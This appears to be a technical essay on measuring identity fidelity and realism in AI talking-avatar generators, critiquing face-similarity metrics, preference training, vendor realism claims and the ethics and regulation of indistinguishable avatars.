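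Likeness to one photograph is too narrow a goal, because a generator can improve on it without looking more like the person in other footage. Guo and colleagues tested TAVR on 158 pairs of videos that show the same person in two scenes. One video supplied the reference footage. The other, the target, supplied the background and speech, and was the real recording against which they compared the result. EchoMimicV3 and LongCat-Video-Avatar, two generators that take a single image, reached a similarity of 0.81 to the reference footage, above TAVR's 0.78 with 20 reference frames. But their similarity to the target was 0.65 and 0.66, no better than TAVR's 0.66.

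Choosing a better photograph may not help much either. HeyGen reports in an online summary of the work that it gave HuMo, another single-image generator, the reference frame most similar to the target. HuMo's similarity score was 0.58, compared with 0.64 for TAVR. However, HuMo scored 0.62 with an ordinary frame in the paper, so the two comparisons probably measured similarity differently.

Copying the reference footage is harder to detect, because a copy reproduces the person's face. In TAVR's first training stage, the reference footage and the target come from the same scene, which teaches the model to copy. The second stage uses clips from different scenes, and the third uses DPO to improve the likeness. The last column of the table gives VideoReward's score for agreement with the text.

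| Training | Similarity to reference footage | Similarity to target | Text alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage only | 0.79 | 0.65 | 7.24 |
| First and second stages | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.85 |
| All three stages | 0.78 | 0.66 | 7.84 |

After the first stage, the model pasted people into new scenes with the wrong lighting, yet its face similarity to the target was only 0.01 below the finished model's. Face similarity therefore hardly distinguishes a pasted face from one that fits its surroundings. Text alignment distinguishes them better, because the prompts describe the setting and sometimes the light. DPO restored the likeness lost in the second stage, while text alignment stayed close to its second-stage level.

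### Three test cases

Suppose a woman uploads a clip of herself, and a generator makes three videos from it.

In the first video, her face looks exactly right in every frame, but only the lips move. The video captures her static identity but lacks the dynamic identity that also makes her recognisable. Its face similarity could still approach 1. Real recordings of the right person averaged 0.861 in HeyGen's evaluation, so the frozen face would then score higher than a typical real recording.

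In the second video, she laughs, although she never laughs in the clip. If this is how she really laughs, the video has high identity fidelity, even though the open mouth and narrowed eyes may lower its face similarity. We can't tell from the clip alone whether the laugh is right, but someone who has often seen her laugh could.

The third video combines her face with a colleague's rapid speech and raised eyebrows. Strangers may notice nothing wrong, but her family would find the video odd, and it fails the definition of identity fidelity. Its face similarity score stays high because ArcFace processes one frame at a time and the average ignores the order of the frames.

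Face similarity could thus put the laughing video, the only faithful one of the three, in last place.

### Rewarding face similarity

TAVR and IPRO both use ArcFace as the judge of identity, but they train on its scores in different ways.

For TAVR, Guo and colleagues generated pairs of videos from the same inputs and labeled the one whose face was more similar to the real target recording as the winner. They kept 800 pairs whose similarity scores differed by at least 0.20 and trained the generator on them with DPO for 400 steps. To keep the generator stable, they added the ordinary flow-matching loss, with half the weight of the DPO loss.

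They also changed the errors in the DPO loss. The generator receives the background as an input, so errors there have nothing to do with identity. A mask $m$, equal to 1 over the person and 0 elsewhere, removes them:

$$e_\theta = \|m \odot (v - v_\theta(x_t, t))\|^2$$

The mask covers the whole person, so clothes and hands still count. The table compares it with two alternatives. The overall score is the sum of VideoReward's three scores.

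| Training | Similarity to reference footage | Similarity to target | Sync-C | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.74 | 0.63 | 7.57 | 16.25 |
| DPO on the whole frame | 0.76 | 0.64 | 7.59 | 16.18 |
| DPO on the person only | 0.78 | 0.66 | 7.60 | 16.42 |
| DPO on the person only, real recording as winner | 0.73 | 0.61 | 6.60 | 13.07 |

The mask at least doubled the gain in similarity. Every score fell below its starting value when the real recording was used as the winner. Guo and colleagues suggest that this destabilises training because real footage differs too much from anything the generator can produce.

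The team used ArcFace to choose the winners, to measure the improvement, and to help select the test videos, discarding pairs of real videos whose faces ArcFace scored as too dissimilar. The test therefore leaves out people whose appearance varies most from one video to another, for whom ArcFace is probably least reliable. The evaluation has no human ratings of identity, so it doesn't show whether viewers would notice the gain of 0.03 or 0.04.

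Shen and colleagues' IPRO needs no pairs, because it differentiates the face score itself. It applies to generators that animate an image from a text prompt, without driving audio. Starting from pure noise, the generator makes a video in eight denoising steps, and the gradient passes back through the last four. The reward compares the generated faces with a pool of faces from a real video of the same person:

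$$R = \frac{1}{F'}\sum_{i=1}^{F'}\,\frac{1}{F}\sum_{j=1}^{F}\cos(\hat u_i, u_j)$$

Here $\hat u_i$ is the embedding of the face in generated frame $i$, $u_j$ is the embedding of the face in real frame $j$, and $F'$ and $F$ are the numbers of frames.

If the reward compared each frame only with the input image, the generator could maximise it by keeping the expression in that image throughout. Comparing each frame with the whole pool reduces this incentive. Suppose the pool contains a neutral face, a smiling face and a turned face. The similarity is 0.80 between the neutral and smiling faces, 0.70 between the neutral and turned faces, and 0.75 between the smiling and turned faces. Copying the neutral face into every frame gives a reward of (1 + 0.80 + 0.70)/3, or 0.83. A face whose embedding points in the average direction of all three gets 0.91.

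But the formula still favours a constant face. If all embeddings have length 1, a frame's average similarity to the pool equals the dot product of its embedding with the pool's average embedding. The same embedding therefore maximises this similarity for every generated frame, whatever the person is doing. The pool weakens the incentive to copy the first frame, but it doesn't reward changes of expression. IPRO relies on a KL penalty to preserve them.

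Shen and colleagues removed each safeguard in turn from the larger Wan2.2 model. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a vision-language model, to find videos where the face stayed unnaturally rigid.

| Training | Face similarity | Videos with a rigid face |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.578 | 7% |
| IPRO | 0.694 | 10% |
| Without the pool | 0.739 | 52% |
| Without the KL penalty | 0.754 | 58% |

A developer who looked only at face similarity would have chosen the version with the most frozen faces. The weight of the penalty relative to the reward also matters. At a tenth of the chosen weight, 52% of faces were rigid, and at ten times the chosen weight, similarity reached only 0.637.

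On the same model, IPRO outperformed GRPO (similarity of 0.633), DPO (0.628) and ordinary fine-tuning with an extra loss for face similarity (0.639). Similarity measured with CurricularFace, a face-recognition network not used in training, rose from 0.581 to 0.699. This is almost the same gain as with ArcFace, so the improvement isn't just a quirk of ArcFace. Shen and colleagues showed 96 volunteers videos made from 50 images. The volunteers preferred IPRO's videos for identity and found them about equal to the starting model's in picture quality, agreement with the text and amount of motion.

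These gains are much larger than TAVR's, but IPRO's training videos and test scenes have small faces, which generators easily distort. A talking avatar's face usually fills much more of the frame, so there is less of this distortion to correct.

### Rewarding human judgements of identity

Three other projects started from people's answers, and each asked a different question.

*Identity-GRPO* (Meng, Zhang et al., 2025) addresses scenes with several people, where a generator may give one person's features to another. Annotators saw the reference images, the prompt and two videos, and chose the video that better preserved the identities or declared a tie. Three annotators labelled each of the 5,000 pairs by majority vote. The guidelines required them to consider visual quality and agreement with the prompt as well as the faces, so the labels don't measure identity alone.

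Wang and colleagues separated these judgements for AnyID. When annotators judged identity, they saw all the available clips of the person but not the prompt. When they judged agreement with the prompt, they saw only the main reference and the requested changes. The researchers kept a pair only if the same video won on both questions, and collected 1,000 such pairs. If the two answers were independent and never tied, this rule would discard half of all pairs, but it prevents training from rewarding a video that looks more like the person but doesn't follow the prompt, such as one with a frozen face when the prompt asks for a laugh.

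For *DreamVideo-Omni*, Wei, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected about 27,500 training videos with yes-or-no labels from annotators for whether each video matched the identity in its reference image. The system handles animals and objects as well as people, so "identity" here is broader than it is for avatars.

Meng and colleagues used their pairs to train a reward model based on Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, with the same formula for ties as VideoReward. On a separate human-labelled test set, it matched people's choices 89.0% of the time, compared with 77.2% for ArcFace and 65.7% for a general 72-billion-parameter vision-language model. Part of the gap between the reward model and ArcFace may come from the guidelines, since ArcFace doesn't measure picture quality or agreement with a prompt.

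Most of the accuracy came from the human labels. Training on them alone gave 85.3%. Adding 10,000 pairs with automatic labels lowered accuracy to 81.2%, because many of those labels were wrong. The team then discarded about half of the automatic labels because they conflicted with a model trained on the human ones. Training first on the remaining automatic pairs and gradually shifting to human pairs gave the final accuracy of 89.0%.

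Wei and colleagues' reward model works directly on latents. It uses the first eight blocks of a Wan2.1 generator to process a noisy latent and the reference image, then estimates whether the two show the same subject. Training the generator with this reward doesn't require decoding the video, which saves memory. The reward can apply at any denoising step, and the gradient passes through only that step.

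This model picked the right video from test pairs 72.0% of the time when trained on yes/no labels, but only 65.6% when trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. Liu and colleagues found the reverse for VideoReward, where training on comparisons worked better than training on ratings. One possible reason is that whether a video shows the right subject has a definite answer more often than how good it looks does.

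Identity-GRPO has the clearest evidence that training on human labels improved identity. Meng and colleagues applied it to two open generators, VACE and Phantom, and asked people which video preserved identity better. People chose the trained version over the original in 76% of cases for VACE and 63% for Phantom. Training had raised the reward model's average score by 0.49 for VACE and 0.25 for Phantom. From those differences, the formula for ties predicts that about 69% and 60% of people with a preference would choose the trained version. The prediction is rough because it uses averages, but people chose the trained version at least as often as predicted, which suggests that the higher scores didn't come from exploiting the reward model.

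Training required one change from DanceGRPO, in which all videos in a group start from the same noise. The reference images already make the videos in a group similar, so Meng and colleagues gave each video its own starting noise. VACE then scored 3.10, compared with 2.72 when the noise was shared.

AnyID's preference training had a much smaller effect on faces. On a scale of 100, ArcFace similarity to all the reference images rose from 72.6 to 73.2, while a vision-language model's score for following instructions about appearance rose from 80.8 to 86.6. The likeness may have improved more than ArcFace can measure, since annotators judged whole videos and could consider the person's manner. We can't tell from AnyID's user study, which compared the finished system with competitors and not with the version before preference training.

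Wei and colleagues compared DreamVideo-Omni with the same amount of further fine-tuning without the reward. The reward raised face similarity from 0.266 to 0.301 in scenes with one subject and from 0.316 to 0.329 in scenes with several. When they made the reward ten times stronger, face similarity in single-subject scenes fell to 0.120 and the videos became less realistic. A reward based on human labels can therefore also make a generator worse, but here face similarity exposed the problem because it wasn't the training target. In IPRO, where face similarity was the target, it kept rising as the faces froze.

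### Where people and face similarity disagree

HeyGen's evaluation of Avatar V measured identity in both ways. Annotators rated each video's identity consistency and visual quality separately, each from 1 to 5. Kling, Veo, OmniHuman and Seedance are commercial video generators.

| System | Face similarity | Human identity rating | Human visual quality rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avatar V | 0.840 | 4.98 | 4.78 |
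| Kling O3 Pro | 0.838 | 4.18 | 4.45 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 0.823 | 4.84 | 4.17 |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 0.732 | 4.70 | 3.81 |
| Veo 3.1 | 0.714 | 4.34 | 4.76 |

Kling almost matches Avatar V on face similarity but has the lowest human rating for identity. OmniHuman scores more than 0.1 below Kling on face similarity but about half a point above it in the human ratings. However, the two measures rank seven of the ten pairs of systems in the same order, and all three exceptions involve Kling.

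The human annotators apparently judged identity separately from picture quality. OmniHuman has the worst picture quality of the five generators but a good identity rating, while Veo has some of the best picture quality and a poor identity rating.

The way HeyGen calculates face similarity may be partly responsible. It compares two frames per second with a single reference image and drops the highest and lowest 10% of the results. In a ten-second clip, this removes the two worst of the twenty frames, so a face that went wrong for a second might not affect the score, though an annotator could well notice it. An unfamiliar manner would also lower the human rating without lowering face similarity. HeyGen doesn't analyse Kling's result, so neither explanation is certain.

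The data are also limited. The automatic scores cover only the 36 test cases for which all five systems produced a valid video, and HeyGen doesn't say whether the human ratings cover the same cases. As few as two people rated each video. They didn't know which system had made it, but they were HeyGen's own annotators, trained to the company's standards. Avatar V averaged 4.98, so no more than one rating in fifty was below 5, and further improvement would barely change the score.

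### Who can judge a likeness?

Most annotators have never met the people in the videos, and psychologists have found that people are poor at matching unfamiliar faces. In *Verification of Face Identities from Images Captured on Video*, Bruce, Henderson and colleagues (1999) asked people to find a face from a video still among ten photographs. They chose correctly only about 70% of the time, even when the pose and expression matched.

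People also mistake variation in a stranger's appearance for a difference between people. In *Variability in Photos of the Same Face* (2011), Jenkins, White and colleagues gave British participants 40 photographs of two Dutch celebrities to sort by identity. Participants who didn't know the celebrities typically made seven or eight piles instead of two. People who knew the faces didn't have this difficulty.

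If annotators who do not know the person mistake new lighting or a new expression for a different person, they may favour the video that most resembles the reference image. Rewards based on their labels could therefore encourage the same copying as a face-similarity reward. Wang and colleagues showed annotators every available clip of each person, which should reduce the problem, although their data has only about three clips per person on average.

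Wang and colleagues used celebrities for AnyID's user study because participants would already know their faces. Participants are also familiar with how these people move and talk. But celebrities may also appear often in a generator's training data, so a good likeness of a famous actor doesn't guarantee a good likeness of a private customer.

The depicted person could also judge fidelity, which would be convenient for HeyGen because its customers record their own clips, but people aren't reliable judges of their own appearance. *Not Looking Yourself* (White, Burton and Kemp, 2016) found that people matched faces more accurately with photographs that strangers had chosen as good likenesses than with photographs that the depicted people had chosen of themselves. Customers may also prefer a flattering avatar to an accurate one, and they rarely watch themselves talk. Their approval matters for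 whether a company should publish the avatar, but it is weak evidence of identity fidelity.

Friends, relatives and colleagues are better placed than annotators to judge dynamic identity, because they have seen the person in many situations and can tell whether an unfamiliar laugh is plausible. Each can judge only a few people, so they couldn't label thousands of training pairs, but they could check the methods used to label them. For example, a developer could show acquaintances two videos with the same face and speech, one with the person's own manner and one with someone else's. If acquaintances picked the right video much more often than annotators did, the annotators' labels would be missing part of dynamic identity. Neither HeyGen's evaluation of Avatar V nor any of the five training projects included such a test.

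## Realism: what it means and how people are tested on it

Realism means passing for a recording. It is easier to test than identity fidelity because almost anyone can form an opinion on whether a video looks recorded, while judging a likeness takes someone who knows the person. A developer can show viewers real and generated clips, ask which are which and count the mistakes. Neither quality guarantees the other, since an invented person can look completely real and an avatar that friends recognise at once can still be obviously generated.

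### What passes for a recording

People easily confuse realism with attractiveness, sharpness and freedom from visible faults, because better generators tend to improve on all four.

If a generator gives a speaker perfect skin, with no pores, shine or stray hairs, many viewers would find the face more attractive than in a recording of the same person. But a good camera would have captured those details, so their absence reveals that the video is generated. HeyGen's annotators compared *Avatar V* with four other systems and complained that the competitors smoothed skin and enhanced the picture so heavily that the videos looked less real. Whether a face looks real also depends on what kind of recording the viewer has in mind. Some phones and meeting apps smooth skin too, so the same face might look real in a video call but not in a studio interview.

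A speaker can also be free of faults and still look generated. Her teeth keep their shape and her lips match the sound, but her head hardly moves and she blinks at regular intervals. An annotator with a list of yes/no questions about faults would find nothing to report. The video might pass for a recording for two seconds, but probably not for a full minute. In HeyGen's ratings of five systems, a higher score for freedom from artefacts did not always come with a higher score for natural movement. Veo 3.1 came second for freedom from artefacts (4.66 out of 5) but fourth for natural movement (3.88). Kling O3 Pro came fourth for freedom from artefacts (4.19) and second for natural movement (4.21).

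A real webcam clip filmed in poor light over a slow connection is blurred and unflattering, and it would score below most generated videos on picture quality. A realism score that ranked it low would be measuring sharpness instead. Blur may even help a generated video pass as real, because it hides the teeth and skin texture that would otherwise show that it was generated.

### Preference and realism

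The question "Which is real?" has a correct answer, so a developer can count errors. If viewers can't tell a recording from a generated video, they will pick the recording half the time. There is no such benchmark for "Which do you prefer?", because no answer is wrong and people could prefer a generated video to a recording even when they know which is which. An annotator may choose a video for its prettier face or its warmer light, and the label doesn't record the reason.

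A system can win preference tests even when almost nobody mistakes its avatars for humans. Tavus, a San Francisco company that makes avatars for live video calls, reports that people preferred its Phoenix-4.5 video model two to one over the nearest competitor in blind tests. But *Griffin*, Tavus' October 2026 announcement of a newer system, reports that no more than 2% of people took an avatar driven by Phoenix-4.5 for a human. The avatar's timing and replies may be partly responsible, since people were talking with it and not just watching.

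These results don't establish that people ever prefer one video while finding the other more realistic. To find out, a developer has to ask the same people both questions about the same pair. Tavus' *Avatar Arena* (2026) uses this design. Participants talk to two anonymous avatars for about 90 seconds each, then choose which they prefer overall, which seemed more human, which was easier and more natural to talk to, and which they would talk to again.

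Viewers can also be wrong about what real faces look like. In a study described in the University of Aberdeen's *AI faces look more real than actual human faces*, people judged AI-generated White faces to be human more often than real people's faces. The effect didn't appear for faces of people of colour. Senior author Amy Dawel attributes this difference to training data that consists disproportionately of White faces. The study used still images, so its results may not hold for moving, speaking faces. But similar errors could affect preference training. If annotators expect real faces to look a certain way, a reward based on which video they think looks more real will push the generator towards that look, even where recordings of real people look different.

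The study also suggests that a single average can hide differences between customers, since an avatar system might be highly realistic for some groups and much less so for others. Avatar V's evaluation does not break down its results by skin colour.

### Avatar V against competitors and recordings

HeyGen asked its annotators both questions, but about different pairs of videos. For the preference test, annotators saw an Avatar V video beside a competitor's video made from the same inputs and chose the better one overall. Three annotators judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner.

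| Competitor | Cases | Avatar V preferred | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seedance 2.0 | 45 | 31 | 68.9% |
| Kling O3 Pro | 69 | 48 | 69.6% |
| Veo 3.1 | 40 | 29 | 72.5% |
| OmniHuman 1.5 | 70 | 60 | 85.7% |

Majority voting makes a preference look stronger than it is among individuals. If each annotator independently prefers Avatar V with probability $p$, a majority of three prefers it with probability $3p^2 - 2p^3$. A 69% win rate then corresponds to about 63% of individual votes, and an 86% win rate to about 76%.

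In the realism test, annotators had to pick the real recording from a pair. Three people judged 18 pairs, and 42 of their 54 answers (77.8%) were correct.

HeyGen's researchers also report that in 11 of the 18 pairs (61.1%), at least one of the three annotators mistook the avatar for the recording, which they take as a sign of strong realism. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three people guessing at random would all be right in only one case out of eight ($0.5^3$). At least one would be wrong in the other 87.5%, or about 16 of 18 pairs. The percentage also rises with the number of annotators. At 77.8% accuracy, at least one of three independent annotators would make a mistake in 53% of pairs, and at least one of ten would do so in 92%, although the videos would be no more realistic.

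In HeyGen's figures, the 12 wrong answers are spread over 11 pairs, so annotators must have made one mistake in each of ten pairs and two in the eleventh. Most annotators therefore identified the real recording in 17 of 18 pairs. By the majority rule used in the preference test, Avatar V beat every competitor in more than two thirds of cases but beat real recordings only once.

HeyGen trains its annotators to spot faults, so ordinary viewers would probably make more mistakes on this test. The test was also small, with 54 answers from only three people. If the answers were independent, the true accuracy could plausibly lie anywhere from 65% to 87%, but the real uncertainty is greater because each person gave many of the answers.

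### Avatar 6 and the doubled percentage

By November 2026, HeyGen was advertising a successor, Avatar 6, as 84.4% indistinguishable from real footage. In HeyGen's test, viewers saw a recording and an avatar side by side, with the same sentence and audio. They correctly picked the recording in 57.8% of 270 answers and the avatar in 42.2%. HeyGen doubled the 42.2% to get 84.4%, so the advertised figure is not the share of viewers who failed to tell the difference.

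If some viewers always spot the recording and the rest guess, half the guesses will be wrong, so doubling the error rate gives the share of viewers who guessed. But the same 42.2% could arise if every viewer had an unreliable sense of which video was real. The scale can also exceed 100%, since an avatar that viewers picked 60% of the time would be 120% indistinguishable.

The result is still impressive without the doubling, because viewers did only slightly better than chance. The difference from chance is probably real, since a split at least this uneven would occur about 1% of the time if all 270 answers were independent guesses.

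Avatar V scores 44.4% on the doubled scale, so Avatar 6 appears to be a large advance, but part of the gap could come from differences between the viewers. Three trained annotators judged Avatar V, while the product page for Avatar 6 doesn't specify who gave the 270 answers or how many clips they saw. The page refers readers to a longer research report for the full comparisons.

HeyGen also showed people one clip at a time. Viewers judged 78.9% of recordings to be real, compared with 65.1% of Avatar 6 clips that used the person's own voice and 56.5% of those that used HeyGen's synthetic voice. An avatar that matched recordings perfectly would therefore score 78.9%, not 100%. Avatar 6 fell about 14 points short of that with the person's own voice and about 22 points short with the synthetic one. The difference between the voices matters for training because a reward computed only from pictures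 doesn't measure how convincing the voice is.

People who saw single clips were right about 57% of the time, averaged over recordings and own-voice avatars, which is almost the same as in the side-by-side test.

### Griffin and the one-minute call

Tavus tested its Griffin system in live conversation, which gives viewers more to judge than a recorded clip. Griffin generates a person's face, voice and replies during a video call, and keeps processing what the other person says and does while it speaks. It can nod while the other person talks and stop when interrupted. Tavus announced on 1 October 2026 that 48% of participants had mistaken Griffin for a real person after a one-minute call. The company called this the first time a system had passed a real-time video Turing test, which measures whether people mistake a machine for a human.

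Antipov (2026), in *ИИ научился притворяться человеком настолько хорошо*, reports that Tavus recruited 54 people from the United States and Europe for the test through an independent research platform. Tavus told them that they would talk to another participant about their plans for the year, then connected them to Griffin-Lite, a preview version. Afterwards, participants summarised what their partner had said and rated the conversation on naturalness, flow, trust and whether they felt heard. Tavus asked them only at the end whether their partner might have been an AI. Twenty-six people had believed it was human, and they were about as confident in their answer (79% on average) as those who had recognised the AI (81%).

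The instructions favoured the avatar, since participants expected a person. More than half never considered during the call that their partner might be artificial. Griffin might do much worse against someone who set out to expose it by asking odd questions or requesting an unusual movement. But the instructions can't explain the whole result, because in an equivalent test of Tavus' earlier system, only one of 41 people (2.4%) took the avatar for a human. Unsuspecting viewers are also the right people to study if the concern is fraud.

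Participants each judged a single partner, so Griffin's 48% needs to be compared with how often they would have accepted a real person. If that figure were 95%, Griffin would still be far from human. A score of 50% would mean Griffin was indistinguishable from a person only if participants had compared the two and picked one. Neither Antipov nor 张 (2026), in *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*, mentions comparison calls with real people. 张 describes a pass as fooling a considerable proportion of people within a short time, which sets no exact threshold.

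An experiment with text chat did include real people for comparison. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, interrogators chose GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time, significantly more often than they chose the actual person. They chose LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time, not significantly more or less often than the people it was compared with.

The table sets each result beside the score that a perfect imitation would get in the same test.

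| Test | Judged real or human | Perfect imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar V beside a recording | 22.2% | 50% |
| Avatar 6 beside a recording | 42.2% | 50% |
| Avatar 6 alone, person's own voice | 65.1% | 78.9% |
| Avatar 6 alone, HeyGen's voice | 56.5% | 78.9% |
| Griffin-Lite, one-minute call | 48% | unknown |

Griffin's result also depends on more than the video, since participants could have noticed a strange reply, an unnatural voice or a late reaction. On VideoFDB, an Nvidia benchmark built from 237 excerpts of real video calls, Griffin-Lite scored 3.83 out of 5 for its own reactions, close to the human score of 3.92. It was further behind in perceiving the other person's signals, scoring 3.73 against 4.20 for humans. The picture was 720p, lower than Avatar 6's 2K, and people may forgive flaws in a call that they would notice in a finished film.

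### Whose preferences count?

A better realism score means that more people mistake a generated video for a recording, and some people object to that. In Nautilus' *Creating Fake People is a Terrible Idea* (2026), the neuroscientist Anil Seth responds to Griffin by arguing that it is never defensible for people to be unable to tell an avatar from a person. He expects indistinguishable avatars to help scammers, exploit lonely people and weaken trust in all communication. He also quotes the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who warned in 2023 that "counterfeit people" could manipulate citizens and so undermine the informed consent that democracy depends on.

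Seth's forecasts of social harm are speculative, but part of his case doesn't depend on them. Anyone who mistakes an avatar for a recording has a false belief about what happened in front of a camera. That matters little in a course on spreadsheets, but it matters more in a customer testimonial or a personal message of thanks, where the viewer assumes that the person said those words.

Seth gives an example from a conference almost a decade ago, where a company proposed to preserve the memories of Holocaust survivors by recording long interviews and playing the relevant clip when a schoolchild asked a question. It would generate answers to questions the interviews didn't cover. Seth had no objection to the recorded clips, but points out that nobody could know whether a survivor would have given the generated answer. Greater realism makes this problem worse, because it removes the visible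 difference between recorded and generated answers.

The people involved in an avatar also want different things from it. Annotators have no stake in how the video is used. Customers may want to be flattered. On its page for Avatar 6, HeyGen promises both its most realistic avatar and one that shows up "as your best self", and these goals conflict if the customer has tired eyes. The person depicted isn't always the customer, and an employee whose company uses her avatar in training videos may care most about controlling what it says.

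The reward does not account for viewers' interest in knowing whether a video is generated or recorded, although viewers are the ones who can be deceived. HeyGen's *2025 AI Insights Report* (2025) surveyed 2,385 consumers and found growing comfort with AI-generated video and avatars in brand content. That supports the use of avatars, but people who are comfortable with a video they know is generated may still object to mistaking one for a recording.

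Realism can serve viewers too. Tavus' chief executive, Hassaan Raza, argues in the company's announcement that awkward pauses and mismatched expressions force people to manage the machine instead of thinking about what they want to say. This is a good argument for natural movement and timing, but it doesn't require anyone to believe that the avatar is human. The ratings of flow and of feeling heard in Tavus' study measure this benefit more directly than the 48% figure does.

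### Consent, moderation and disclosure

Developers can reply that these problems should be solved outside the reward. The depicted person can give consent, moderators can block harmful videos and a label can inform viewers, all without making the avatar look worse. Deliberate flaws would also be a poor warning, since viewers already mistake many real recordings for fakes.

HeyGen's stated policy covers the first two. Anyone represented by a custom avatar must explicitly verify it and can ask for its removal at any time. Uploaded and generated content goes through automated review and then to human moderators, who look for fraud, harassment, misinformation and other violations. HeyGen may remove the content, suspend the account or report the matter to the authorities.

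Such controls can have a real effect. HeyGen's comparison with Veo 3.1 covers only 40 of its 70 test cases, and the one with Seedance 2.0 only 45, because some commercial services refuse to process celebrity likenesses. But platform controls apply only on the platform, so someone who runs a public model such as TAVR on their own hardware doesn't have to pass a consent check.

Tavus has so far limited Griffin-Lite to a small group of testers. 张 reports that the company says it did this because the avatar is too humanlike, and that it is developing mandatory disclosure before a wider release.

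In the European Union, Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers to design systems that interact directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. That exception is harder to rely on as avatars become more realistic. For recorded videos, the Act defines a deepfake partly by its resemblance to existing people and partly by whether it would falsely appear authentic, so a talking avatar with high identity fidelity and realism fits the definition closely. Businesses and other professional users who publish a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, with a lighter duty for evidently creative or satirical works. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties apply from 2 August 2026.

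The Act also requires providers of generators to mark their output in a machine-readable form. This matters because a visible label is easily lost when someone crops the video or reposts it without the caption. The next viewer then has only the picture and sound to go on.

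## When clear pictures, accurate lips and natural movement conflict

To pass for a recording, a talking avatar needs a clear picture, accurate lips and natural movement, but improving one can damage another. *Ex-Omni-2D* (2026) tests five guidance settings, which control how strongly a generator follows its inputs. For 200 requests, five professional annotators ranked the videos separately on lips, facial movement and gestures. The table gives the average ranks, where lower is better.

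| Guidance (general / audio) | Lips | Facial movement | Gestures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 / 1 | 3.23 | 2.57 | 2.01 |
| 2 / 2 | 2.56 | 2.19 | 1.76 |
| 3.5 / 8.5 | 2.28 | 2.51 | 1.70 |
| 4 / 4 | 1.78 | 1.86 | 1.58 |
| 8 / 8 | 2.53 | 2.99 | 1.57 |

The strongest setting had the best gestures but the worst facial movement. Its average over the three columns (2.36) was still better than the weakest setting's (2.60), so a developer who looked only at averages would miss that facial movement had become worse.

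A preference pair can contain the same trade-off. Suppose the winner's lips score two points higher than the loser's, but its movement scores one point lower. The winner's average is half a point higher, and DPO then makes everything about the winner more probable, including its stiffer movement. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025) call this a reward conflict in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*. They trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on equally sized sets of pairs and compared each result with the starting model on six automatic scores. The average win rate was 66.7% after training on random pairs, 59.0% after training only on pairs with a conflict, and 78.7% after training only on pairs without one.

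Even without a conflict, training may improve only the easiest property. If the winner is both sharper and more natural in its movement, the generator may learn the sharpness first. Once that alone makes the winner much more probable than the loser, the DPO loss is close to zero and the generator learns little about movement from the pair. Jang and colleagues saw a similar imbalance in their method, which trains the generator with labels for whether each image won, tied or lost on each criterion. The trained model won 96% of comparisons on attractiveness but only 49% on agreement with the prompt. When they randomly hid some of these labels during training, the win rates became 92% and 58%.

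### Pareto dominance

One video Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Here are three invented videos of the same avatar, scored from 1 to 5:

| Video | Picture | Lips | Movement | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.00 |
| B | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3.67 |
| C | 3 | 2 | 3 | 2.67 |

Pairing the video with the highest average score with the one with the lowest selects A over C. But A moves less naturally than C, so training on this pair would teach the generator to produce less natural movement. Requiring the preferred video to dominate the other excludes this pair. It also excludes pairing A with B, because each is better than the other on at least one criterion. The only remaining pair is B over C, and B is better on all three criteria. A and B form the Pareto frontier, the set of videos that no other video dominates.

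*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models* (Lee, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested a related rule on images. The researchers generated 16 images per prompt and scored them for general preference, agreement with the prompt and attractiveness. They took winners from the Pareto frontier, the images that no other image dominates, and losers from the images that dominate no others. When they trained the generator SDXL with DPO, this rule gave a 78.6% win rate for attractiveness over the starting model, compared with 71.9% for pairs selected by summed scores. The other two scores also improved slightly. However, a winner may still not dominate its paired loser, so some conflicts can remain.

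Strict dominance discards a lot of data. If the criteria were independent and videos never tied, a rule with two criteria, like AnyID's, would keep half of all pairs. Three criteria would keep a quarter, and five would keep a sixteenth. Jang and colleagues used five and kept 18% of their pairs, which is more than a sixteenth because their criteria overlap.

Dominance also doesn't depend on the size of a difference. In the guidance test, setting 4 / 4 was far better than 8 / 8 on lips and facial movement, but it doesn't dominate 8 / 8 because its gestures ranked 0.01 lower. Neither A nor B dominates the other, so a developer still has to decide how much lip accuracy to give up for better movement.

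### AlignHuman: separate labels for separate steps

*AlignHuman* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, June 2025) keeps the conflicting videos and uses each label only for the property it describes. The system, from ByteDance, animates a person's face and body from an image, speech and text.

The team trained nine versions of the generator with different data and guidance. For each of 10,000 sets of inputs, four versions chosen at random made one video each. Annotators ranked the four videos once for visual fidelity and once for motion quality, so the same video could come first in one ranking and last in the other. The team discarded very poor videos to keep the data close to what the starting model produces.

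The researchers also studied when movement and detail take shape. At each of 50 denoising steps, they used the current velocity to estimate the finished video. The amount of body movement settled after about ten steps, while hand-keypoint confidence, their measure of fidelity, kept rising until the end. Skipping the first ten steps changed the movement noticeably but had little effect on fidelity. This makes sense because heavy noise hides fine details such as fingers more than it hides large movements.

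Training therefore splits the denoising process at $0.2T$, where $T$ is its full length. Motion pairs train one LoRA adapter for the first fifth, and fidelity pairs train another for the rest. Only one adapter is active at any step, during both training and generation. Each adapter gets half of the training, so the early steps get far more training than they would if all steps were sampled evenly.

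In the table, hand-motion variance measures how much the hands move.

| Training | Hand-motion variance | Hand-keypoint confidence | Sync-C | FVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40.0 | 0.869 | 7.220 | 32.5 |
| Ordinary DPO | 40.8 | 0.901 | 7.313 | 32.2 |
| Fidelity adapter only | 42.7 | 0.910 | 7.517 | 30.6 |
| Motion adapter only | 46.5 | 0.869 | 7.519 | 30.6 |
| Both criteria, not split by step | 46.3 | 0.895 | 7.550 | 31.1 |
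| Split method | 48.6 | 0.910 | 7.525 | 28.0 |

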